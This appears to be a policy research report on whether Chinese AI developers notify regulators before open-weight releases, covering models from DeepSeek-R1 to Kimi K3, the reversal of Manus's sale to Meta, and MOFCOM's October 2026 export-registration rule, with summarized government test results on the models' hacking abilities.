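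Developers in a hurry can ignore a recommendation, even if it guides more cautious ones. Chen reported that authorities began building a benchmark in July. It could have more effect than a recommendation if the CAC made it part of registration and required companies to repeat it for every major model. Officials would then receive evidence about dangerous abilities before a chatbot gained them.

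## Open-weight releases from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

Chinese developers published the weights of at least eleven major models between January 2025 and August 2026. There is no public record of a developer telling officials about any of these releases in advance, or of an official trying to stop one. Publishing weights did not require a separate filing at the time, so the releases can't show whether developers would obey a filing rule. They provide only thin evidence about whether developers speak to officials informally and whether they disclose dangerous abilities, because such conversations rarely become public.

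### The law before October 2026

The 2023 rules on public AI services did not apply to a developer that only uploaded weights to Hugging Face, because people download the files and run them on their own machines. The developers of the eleven models also ran chatbots or sold access in China, but once they had registered a service, they did not have to register each new model it used.

China's older export rules already required firms to register contracts for technology they could freely export. But a free download involves no signed contract, and there is no public case of officials applying this requirement to weights before October 2026.

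Proposals by Chinese legal scholars also suggest that no specific duty existed. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a roundtable that the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held in May 2026. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a filing process for ordinary open-source technology, export controls and a security assessment for the most advanced technology, and a near-ban on publishing core technology that affects national security. He would have had little reason to propose a filing for ordinary models if one already existed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted the government to bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. These ideas were still proposals in mid-August.

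Officials could have intervened without a new rule, as the CAC reportedly did when it asked Didi to delay its overseas listing despite having no legal power over such listings. No such request about a particular model's weights has become public. If officials made one and the developer complied, the model would be missing from the record, like the companies that may have quietly agreed to postpone their listings in 2021.

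### Eleven releases and two known contacts

Most of the 2025 dates below come from *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study of Chinese open-weight developers. The date for Kimi K2 Thinking comes from CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, which judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

| Model and developer | Announced | Weights published | Known contact with officials beforehand | Known official reaction |
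|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | Same day | The premier had invited DeepSeek's founder to a symposium | Local governments adopted DeepSeek's models |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 29, 2025 | Same day | None | None |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 11, 2025 | Same day | None | None |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | July 28, 2025 | Same day | None | None |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 6, 2025 | Same day | None | None |
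| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | Same day | None | None |
| DeepSeek V4 | By early July 2026 | By early July 2026 | None | None |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | June 16, 2026 | None | None |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | None | Xi Jinping endorsed open source in general the next day |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | By mid-August 2026 | By mid-August 2026 | Alibaba took part in MOFCOM talks on advanced models | None |
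| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 14, 2026 | August 28, 2026 | Z.ai took part in the same talks | None |

"None" in the table means only that no contact or reaction is publicly known. If a founder privately called the CAC the night before a launch, the entry would still be "None".

The two documented contacts were about things other than advance notice of a release. The premier's invitation recognized DeepSeek's earlier work. MOFCOM's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which became public on July 7, 2026, were about limiting foreign access to advanced models in general. The options went as far as barring companies from releasing such models publicly, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Cheung and Wang report that officials at the meetings also suggested treating the leaking or theft of AI technology as an offense under the National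 Security Law.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights within eight weeks of the news. Alibaba had kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 behind its programming interface earlier in the year, but it went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8, apparently after Kimi K3 came out. Both companies knew by then that officials were worried. The ministry probably had not asked them to stop, because two prominent companies would hardly both have defied it within weeks, and neither is known to have suffered for publishing. ByteDance, the third company, kept its Doubao models closed, as it had before the talks.

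None of the eleven releases led to a publicly known penalty, but that record is statistically compatible with a true penalty rate of up to about 24 percent. The releases are also far from independent, since four developers made all of them and each could see that the others had gone unpunished. We can't calculate a similar limit for how often developers gave prior notice, because nobody outside the companies and the government has confirmed a case in which a developer gave notice or one in which it didn't.

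### What officials knew about R1

DeepSeek was a low-profile laboratory in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that it succeeded with limited direct state support, if any. On December 26, 2024, it released its V3 model, which attracted wide attention among AI specialists. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, then invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium held on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

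Somebody in the central government had therefore been in touch with the company before R1 came out. The CAC had also known of DeepSeek's chatbot since about early 2024. We don't know whether Liang or anyone else at the company mentioned R1 to an official. They could easily have done so when accepting the invitation, but the company had no duty to bring it up.

The reaction to R1 suggests that any warning to officials made little impression. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the Stanford researcher Graham Webster writes that DeepSeek revealed a smaller Chinese lag than people abroad had assumed, and that many officials in China had probably made the same mistake. If officials were surprised, DeepSeek may have told them nothing, or it may have told them that a new reasoning model was coming, which would have meant little to anyone who had never compared such a model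 with its American rivals.

Officials could not have relied on published safety results either. DeepSeek published R1's technical report two days after the launch. A 12-page safety report came later, with a peer-reviewed version of the paper, when R1's weights were already available to download.

DeepSeek had many more links with the state afterwards. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had reportedly built versions of its models into their systems. State media described arrangements in which local data agencies adapted the models and sent feedback to DeepSeek's staff. Some DeepSeek executives also reportedly came under travel restrictions. Meinhardt and colleagues mention these restrictions as a sign that official attention has drawbacks, but do not link them to any failure to notify regulators.

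By July 2026 the state had also become an investor. According to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast recorded the week Kimi K3 came out, DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan from investors including the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. Liang put in 20 billion yuan of his own money to protect his control of the company. Shareholders and large customers often hear about a product before the public does, so by the time of DeepSeek V4 officials had several ordinary ways to learn of a new model. That makes it less likely than it was with R1 that DeepSeek told officials nothing before the release, but nobody has reported what it told anyone about V4. An investment fund or a city data office is also a different part of the state from the CAC.

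### Kimi K3's eleven days

Within a day of its announcement on July 16, 2026, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to overtake Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known leaderboard for web programming. Shen (2026) had reported on July 8 that analysts thought Beijing might soon restrict open-weight models because of Z.ai's progress with GLM-5.2. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told her that China might come to find such models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

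On July 17, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and called on his audience to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In the same speech, he said China must "ensure security and controllability", asked for laws, technical monitoring and early warning of risks, and closed by urging better safeguards against loss of control. Many foreign readers took the phrase about openness as a promise that Chinese models would stay open. Webster notes that the phrase goes back to a 2017 plan, which predates modern large language models. He reads the speech as leaving the balance between openness and control undecided.

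Xi's speech probably encouraged Moonshot, which had announced Kimi K3 but not yet published the weights when he praised open source in front of China's AI industry. It would also have made it harder for a middle-ranking official to argue that week for holding the weights back. But the speech was not an approval of the model. Xi's staff had presumably drafted it well before the launch, and ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang doubts that such speeches give the CAC specific instructions.

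The British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 while its weights were still unpublished. They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to build working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a scale that gives credit for partial progress, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target machine. The best American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

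The testers also ran Kimi K3 in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access.

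They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, which matters more for an open-weight model than the scores do. UK AISI has pointed out that people can remove a model's safeguards once they can download it, but an attacker would have had little need to do so with Kimi K3.

The institutes first published their assessment on July 23 and revised it on August 12. If the first version already included the finding on safeguards, Chinese officials could have read it on an American government website four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights. They could also have tried the model from July 16. A foreign government produced useful test results within a week of the launch, and a Chinese agency with competent testers could have done the same.

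Even if Moonshot gave no notice before the announcement, officials had eleven days to object before it published the weights. Either they chose to allow the release or nobody with the authority to object was paying attention. The model received so much publicity that it is hard to believe officials didn't know about it, though it is much more plausible that they didn't know what it could do to a computer network.

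Moonshot's reason for waiting is also unclear. Lily Ottinger, another ChinaTalk writer, thought the delay might mean that laboratories were taking the risks more seriously. Moonshot may instead have wanted to be the only company selling access to Kimi K3 for eleven days.

Some people in the industry did not think there was much to report. On July 17 a senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changed little. The engineer argued that most people lacked the computing power to use them to threaten China, and that the United States, which had the power, already had better models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs hardware worth perhaps a couple of million dollars to run, but an attacker can rent hardware by the hour or pay another company that hosts the model. When AISI later tested the successor model, it put the cost of a successful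 attack on a simulated network at about $42.

### Two explanations for the silence

Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the most permissive scenario in ChinaTalk's July essay, argues that regulators do not seem to test new models for hacking or biological abilities, and that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out without any visible scrutiny. He still expects a developer to seek informal approval for a truly dangerous model, but he said on the podcast that officials would step in only if the developer told them of the danger and they believed it.

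Zakaria argues that officials made no fuss about these models because no developer thought it had anything alarming to tell them. He infers this from the lack of visible scrutiny, but Kimi K3's launch would have looked the same if Moonshot had described the model to the CAC in June and an official had told it to go ahead.

Zakaria's colleagues disagree about how much contact the CAC has with the laboratories. Zhang thinks they are probably in close touch, whatever the registration rules require, and that the CAC probably has some idea of what a model can do before its release. She bases this on things she has heard, not on a specific case. Ottinger got a less reassuring impression from talks with Chinese researchers, who planned to make their models exactly as safe as the law required and give safety no further thought, because they were short of computing power. No law at the time required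 them to tell anyone about a model's hacking abilities. But the researchers who train a model may not know what their company's government-relations staff tell the CAC.

Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped companies from publishing weights, by legal means or otherwise, so officials must not have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He offers several reasons why they might have been unconcerned.

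- Open models bring China customers, prestige and a cheap answer to American chip controls.
- Officials trust their control of the domestic internet, so they don't expect dissidents with a downloaded model to threaten Party rule.
- China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers, and an attacker needs skill, money and a motive as well as a model.
- Officials can answer a biological danger with measures short of a ban, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.
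- The best Chinese models are roughly six months behind the American ones, so American companies should run into any new danger first.

Webster's argument explains official restraint well, but it doesn't show that developers gave notice. Officials may tolerate a release because the developer has briefed them and they accept the risk. They may also have read about the model in the news and seen no reason to act, or decided that open releases are good for China without assessing the risk of each one.

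Officials' inaction is evidence of what they thought of a model's risk only if they knew about the release in time to stop it. They had eleven days between the announcement of Kimi K3 and the release of its weights, and two weeks for GLM-5.3, so their inaction in those cases is some evidence. DeepSeek released R1's weights when it announced the model. If nobody had told officials about R1 beforehand, they had no decision to make, and their power to stop it is not evidence of how they judged the risk.

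Several Chinese experts raised the last reason on Webster's list with Webster, who suggests it may lead officials to believe they would have time to block upcoming Chinese releases if an American model caused trouble. This also depends on good information, because officials would need to know which Chinese model was coming, when, and how closely it matched the American one. They could not have learned this from published results before most launches. A state that plans to intervene at the last moment therefore needs advance notice from developers more than a state that licenses every model does.

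### Test results and the delay of GLM-5.3

Chinese developers rarely published safety results by the time they launched a model. In the SemiAnalysis count reported by China Economic Review, only nine of 857 models had results available by launch. The count covered all four developers in the table and ran until September 15, 2026, after the last of these releases.

GLM-5.2 was typical of these releases. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, both overall and in hacking. Z.ai's announcement presented the model as excellent at programming, but the company had published no results on its hacking ability or safeguards. In CAISI's tests, the model refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step.

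Two months later, Z.ai acted differently with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights when it announced the model on August 14 (SiliconANGLE, *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades*, 2026). Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, and that Z.ai wanted to strengthen its protections first. The weights came out on August 28 with a document that included a section on hacking. It said these abilities had grown faster than expected, with the largest gains "further up the exploitation chain", meaning closer to a finished attack.

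| Z.ai's own test results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 |

By these figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws and worse at exploiting them than the leading American models Z.ai compared it with. Its ExploitBench score had more than doubled since June.

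Z.ai said it had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of GLM-5.3's abilities, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The license also requires a security review before an organization with more than $10 billion in annual revenue offers the model to others as a service. That condition would cover a large cloud company but not a criminal group, which would be unlikely to comply with the license anyway.

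A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher and lists the protections Z.ai added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring, and can remove the training to refuse. The extra two weeks therefore did more for users of Z.ai's own service than for people who might be harmed by someone running their own copy.

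The delay was more useful to officials. Two weeks before Z.ai released the weights, they learned that the company considered the model unusually good at hacking, which was more warning than they got from any other release in the table. But they learned it at the same time as everyone else, unless Z.ai had told them earlier. Z.ai did not mention a regulator in any of its reported statements. It had taken part in MOFCOM's talks at least five weeks before the announcement, so it knew what worried the ministry, and officials may have asked for the delay. Z.ai could also have decided on it alone, to avoid blame for an attack or because Anthropic had won attention by holding back Mythos. Cornelißen reports that Z.ai published the weights later than the date it had announced. The evaluation may have taken longer than planned, or Z.ai may have been waiting for an answer from officials.

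## Manus's sale to Meta

AI technology can leave China through the sale of a company as well as through the publication of a model's weights. Manus, a startup founded in Beijing, moved to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to the American company Meta that December, apparently without filing for the Chinese security review that officials later said applied. In April 2026 China ordered the companies to undo the sale. This is the only known case in which officials intervened after a company founded in China had moved its AI technology abroad. It is mainly evidence about companies skipping filings, and this filing was effectively a request for approval, since a buyer may not take control until officials clear the deal.

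### The move and the sale

Manus is an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks such as coding or market research with little supervision. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, set up in April 2022, built the early version, according to a Chinese lawyer's chronology published by the legal directory Chambers. A related company in Singapore followed around 2023. Manus opened to invited users in March 2025, and that spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment.

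In July 2025 Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved its headquarters to Singapore. The move got around American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad, according to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). Chinese media reported the restructuring as it happened, and no official is known to have objected. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

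Manus announced on December 29, 2025 that it was joining Meta. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) puts the price at about $2 billion, though other reports put it at $2.5 billion. According to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), Meta said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would end its services and operations in China. Caixin also dates the deal's completion to late December, so officials who first heard of it from the announcement had at most two days to stop it before it closed.

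### From the review to the buyback

On January 8, 2026, MOFCOM spokesperson He Yadong said the ministry and other departments would assess whether the deal complied with the rules on export controls, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* translates the statement and cites a Financial Times report that the ministry was also reviewing whether Manus's move to Singapore had required an export licence.

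In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing from Singapore, where both were based. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to the Financial Times report summarized in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country. The Wall Street Journal described the instruction as guidance, not a formal ban. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said on April 2 that it was not aware of the situation, which may have been true, since the NDRC had held the meeting.

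The NDRC announced the decision on April 27 in a single sentence, prohibiting the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and telling the parties to withdraw from the deal. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta. The parties could not appeal, because Chinese law makes security review decisions final. Meta said the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". The decision was the first to order companies to reverse a completed deal under China's 2021 security review rules, according to the law firm O'Melveny's note *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

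Undoing the sale took most of the summer. At the start of June, Meta cut off Manus's staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) reported that Manus said on August 11 it would become independent again and delete data that some users had generated since December 29. Tencent and other early investors, whom Meta had already paid for their shares, raised money and bought the company back. They had reportedly planned to pay at least $2 billion, the value Meta had put on the company, according to 信報's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*.

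On October 8 Manus announced more than $500 million in new funding. The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The round valued Manus at $4 billion. People familiar with the matter told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that officials had by then lifted the travel restrictions on both founders (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, 2026).

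### Which filings the law required

The 2021 rules require the parties to file before a foreign investor takes control of a business in certain sensitive sectors, including important information technology and "key technologies". *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that a minority stake can count as control if it gives the investor enough influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A full three-stage review takes 105 business days, about five months, and officials can extend it.

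Neither Meta nor Manus filed for review, according to Shen Ziying, a lawyer who specializes in these reviews. Shen was speaking to Yuyuantantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, whose commentary is summarized in Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*. Shen's account is probably right, though it is not an official finding. If the companies had filed and then closed the deal without waiting for an answer, state media would have had an even stronger accusation to make. Meta says it complied with the law, which is consistent with not filing if it believed no filing was required.

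Chinese law had several other filings that might have applied to the move or the sale.

| Filing | When the law requires it | Did it apply to Manus? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment security review | Before a foreign buyer takes control of a sensitive business | Yes, in the officials' view |
| Technology export licence | Before technology on the restricted list goes abroad | Unclear |
| Outbound investment filings | When a Chinese company puts money, shares or technology into a foreign one | Depends on how Manus moved its assets, which is not public |
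| Data export assessment | Before "important data" leaves China | Unclear |
| Merger notification | When at least two of the companies each have mainland sales above 800 million yuan, among other tests | Probably not |

MOFCOM listed some of these as areas it would assess, but officials never announced a finding on any of them. We don't know whether Manus made any of these other filings when it left China.

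The export licence was the most likely of these to matter. The list then in force restricted some AI technologies, such as speech recognition and AI interfaces, but the lawyer writing for Chambers notes that this entry covered only technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. Manus's agent ran on Western language models and served mostly foreign users, so it is unclear whether the entry covered it. Even if the technology was unrestricted, the older export rules would have required Manus to register any contract transferring it from the Beijing company to Singapore.

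The merger test is easier to apply. To meet it, Manus would have needed 800 million yuan in revenue from mainland China alone, where it had stopped offering its service. Its worldwide revenue was running at about $125 million a year in December 2025, barely above that threshold.

### How clear the duty was

The deal plainly met two of the three conditions for a security review, since Meta was a foreign investor and was taking full control. The third condition was that the deal be an investment in China, and it was less clear whether buying a company in Singapore counted. The rules cover investments made "directly or indirectly", so a cautious lawyer could have seen the risk. But the law firm Dacheng, writing before the order, thought a review might face "technical constraints" if Meta was not buying shares or assets of any mainland company. In *China's Regulatory Toolkit for Meta's Acquisition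 of Manus*, Dacheng considered export controls one of the government's most workable options.

Other specialists also expected officials to use export controls, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*. In January, Geopolitechs had written that China might not penalize Manus at all, because the company seemed to have cut its ties with the country. If specialists misjudged what officials would do, Manus and Meta may have believed they had nothing to file.

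Officials probably chose the security review because it was the only suitable option. O'Melveny points out that export and data rules could not have reversed a change of ownership. The market regulator could have reviewed the merger, but it would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons. The security review let officials examine a deal that nobody had filed and cancel it without explanation.

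State media later argued that the law had always covered such a sale, because officials look at where a company's technology, staff and data came from, and moving to Singapore doesn't change that. The Chambers article similarly interprets the order's unusual use of the word "project" as a sign that officials were looking beyond the shares of one Singaporean company. But it concedes that nobody could have said in advance how much of a connection to China was enough for the law to apply.

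The rules let companies consult the review office before filing, and Geopolitechs reports that companies often sound out regulators while still designing a deal. It isn't publicly known whether Manus or Meta did. An official who learned of the plan could have said no, or told them to file and wait five months. The only specific penalty Zhou mentions for failing to file is credit-related sanctions. A company unsure whether it has to file could therefore see more immediate risk in asking than in keeping quiet. A developer unsure whether officials would object to a model faces a similar choice.

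### What officials could still reach

By December 2025 Manus had no offices or customers in mainland China. Chinese regulators could still reach its founders, who came to Beijing when the NDRC summoned them and then could not return to Singapore for at least five months. Xiao had also held 28 percent of the original Beijing company in early 2025. Meta had reason to cooperate too, since by Dacheng's figures it earned about $18 billion from mainland China in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue.

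The financial cost to Manus was modest. There is no public record of a fine, and regulators told the company that its operations would not suffer once it had separated from Meta. The October round valued Manus at a little under $3.5 billion before the new money, about 75 percent more than Meta had paid. Its revenue had grown even faster, from an annual rate of $100 million at the time of the sale to about $500 million by June, so it might have been worth as much or more under Meta. A founder studying the case would probably worry more about being unable to go home than about the money.

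The state also got much of the company back. A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that Chinese investors are now its leading owners. Manus kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised on October 8 were in Beijing.

New rules followed, as they had after Didi's listing. Around the start of June, China introduced tougher outbound-investment rules that give regulators more power to block cross-border AI deals, according to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*. The export registration that began in October also covers changes of control. A company that took Manus's route today would find it harder to claim it did not know that officials expected to be told.

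### Selling a company and publishing a model

Officials first commented publicly ten days after Manus announced the sale, and they ordered it reversed less than four months later. The sale could still be undone after that delay because the investors could buy the shares back, but officials couldn't have recalled published model weights.

Even the sale was only partly reversible. Meta owned Manus for about five months before it cut the company off from its data systems. Meta's engineers may have learned how the agent worked, and an order to return the shares can't remove that knowledge.

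Officials may also have objected to the sale because it would have put a promising company, its engineers and its future products under an American owner. An open-weight release doesn't do that. When Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a model, foreigners get a copy, but the laboratory and its staff stay in China. Xi Jinping has also praised open source. Officials' anger over Manus therefore doesn't mean that they would react as strongly to an unannounced release of an ordinary model. Nor is the Manus case evidence of how they would react to a model that could attack Chinese banks, which would worry them for a different reason.

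Manus's best excuse for not filing was that it had become a foreign company. Most leading Chinese laboratories can't say that, because their staff, computing power and investors are largely in China. DeepSeek, for example, was raising at least $12 billion in October with Tencent's backing, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. Officials had also warned Moonshot and ByteDance about their foreign ties by April, when Beijing was considering requiring AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment, according to the Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). These laboratories would find it harder than Manus did to believe that they had no duty to report, and they have more to lose by displeasing officials.

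One case can't show how often companies leave China without the required filings. Other Chinese technology firms have set up headquarters in Singapore, and CCTV's affiliate stressed that the state had never prohibited this. Nobody has published a count of how many of them are AI companies, or how many of those told officials first.

The order may also have made leaving China early more attractive. Fortune suggested that founders might now set up abroad from the start, because staying in China means giving up American money and chips, and leaving later invites scrutiny when they try to sell. A laboratory that had never been based in China would have much less reason to notify Chinese officials before releasing a model, and officials would have less power over it if it didn't.

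## Export registration of AI models since October 2026

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) spent much of 2026 asking AI companies how it should control exports of their technology, and on October 16 it began requiring them to register some exports in advance. The rule most likely covers publishing a powerful model's weights. If so, it is the first written rule that requires developers to notify an official before an open-weight release. DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly registered within a week. It is not publicly known whether Moonshot registered before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which British testers found comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking.

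### The talks before the rule

Officials began drafting the new controls in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuantantian, a CCTV-affiliated account. MOFCOM's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai became public in early July. On July 21, the Financial Times reported that the ministry had discussed with the companies whether to let foreigners download the weights of their most advanced models and whether to limit transfers of important training data abroad, according to a summary in Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*. The ministry was also considering controls on chip technology and on foreign purchases of promising start-ups. People in the industry warned regulators about tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

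Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers from Dacheng's Beijing office, took part in the discussions. They told Yuyuantantian, an account tied to state television, that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry advanced, and that the October draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. Such an account has an incentive to present the process as harmonious, but the outcome supports what the lawyers said. The ministry went from asking in July whether foreigners should be able to download the best Chinese models at all to promising in October that open releases would get licenses almost automatically.

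These talks are evidence of informal contact between companies and the ministry. They don't show that any company described an unreleased model, since companies can argue about a rule without mentioning their next product. But the meetings went on for months, so officials had opportunities to ask about upcoming models.

### What the announcement requires

Announcement No. 48, which MOFCOM issued with the Ministry of Science and Technology, makes a proposal and imposes a duty. The proposal would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The public could comment until November 15, and no final version was publicly known in early December.

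The duty took effect at once. Until the final list is in force, anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list must first register on MOFCOM's online platform. The duty also covers exports that had begun by October 16 but were not complete. For example, a developer that had licensed a model to a foreign company in September but not yet handed it over would have to register. Without the interim duty, companies could have moved technology abroad while the ministry was still reading comments.

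MOFCOM (商务部) named four kinds of transaction that require registration.

- The owner transfers a technology to someone abroad, for instance by selling the intellectual property.
- The owner licenses a technology in China for use abroad.
- A foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of a technology in China, as would have happened in a sale like Manus's.
- MOFCOM explicitly requires registration in some other case, by a notice or similar means.

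To register, a company mainly has to give the basic facts of the deal, such as the recipient, destination and price, and not test results. It can put several technologies on one form if they go to the same recipient at the same time. Otherwise it generally has to file separately for each.

A MOFCOM spokesperson said in a Q&A carried by 央视新闻 that exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They can consult the two ministries if they run into difficulty. The announcement sets no penalty for failing to register, although the trade laws it is based on may. Manus and Meta similarly had to judge for themselves whether their deal needed a security review. A developer that wrongly decides it is exempt may learn of the mistake only after publishing its model's weights online.

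### Which models are on the list

The draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, according to Rong Zhihui's 2026 article in the magazine 南风窗, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*.

1. The developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its abilities are at the world's leading level, meaning among the top ten.

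Rong applied the tests to four Chinese models.

| Model | Parameters | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | More than 2 trillion | Meets the size test, but its weights are already public |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | More than 2 trillion | Meets the size test, but the open version is already public |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | More than 2 trillion | Meets the size test, and Baidu has not published the weights |
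| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Too small for the size test but in the world's top ten, and its weights are already public |

A model can meet one of the first two tests without meeting the other. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters used for each token (a word or piece of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. In a mixture-of-experts model, a design DeepSeek helped to popularize, only a small share of the parameters are used for any one token. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, 60 billion of them used for each token, on 40 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (6 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13), or about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. That is about a seventh of the computation threshold, but the model is on the list because of its size.

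A developer can check the first two tests against its own records before a release. The third is much harder to apply, because a model has no public ranking until people outside the company have tried it. Leaderboards also rank models differently, and the top ten changes from month to month. A laboratory with a small but very capable model could therefore honestly misjudge whether it has to register, and one that wanted to avoid registering would have an excuse.

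A model of any size can be on the list because of its training data. The draft prohibits exports of models that provide services after training on China's "core data", and restricts those trained on "important data". Both are legal categories for information that bears on national security. The list also covers some AI agents, with one entry restricting planning technology that can break a job into at least 20 steps with sufficient accuracy and complete at least 90 percent of them. Rong thought the agent products of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai might fall under such entries if the companies deployed them abroad.

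Two other entries concern hacking directly. Xinhua reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. The ministry explained that attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, the defense industry and government systems.

It is unclear whether these entries cover a general-purpose model that can also write malware. Most strong programming models can write some, so a broad reading would ban many of the open releases that the ministry wants to encourage. Officials more likely had specialized tools in mind. But the ambiguity gives a developer a reason to describe its model vaguely. If it registers a "large language model for writing and coding", as Lantern did in the invented case, it can expect an automatic license under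 the final rules. If it says the model is exceptionally good at producing malware, an official might decide that the technology is on the prohibited list, in which case the developer could not get a license.

### Whether publishing weights is an export

MOFCOM did not include publishing weights among the four transactions. The closest of the four is licensing a technology for use abroad. Developers usually publish weights under a license that lets anyone in the world use them, so an open release fits the ordinary meaning of those words.

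The ministry's spokesperson also listed open-sourcing AI technology among the technology exports that will get automatic licenses, which implies that the ministry considers it an export. MiniMax read the rule the same way, since it told investors that it had completed the registration required for open-sourcing its models and for licensing them abroad.

The form is poorly suited to open releases, because a developer that uploads weights to Hugging Face has no single recipient, doesn't know which countries the model will reach and charges nothing. A company could argue that MOFCOM designed the registration for deals between two named parties, but that argument is weaker now that at least one company has registered open releases.

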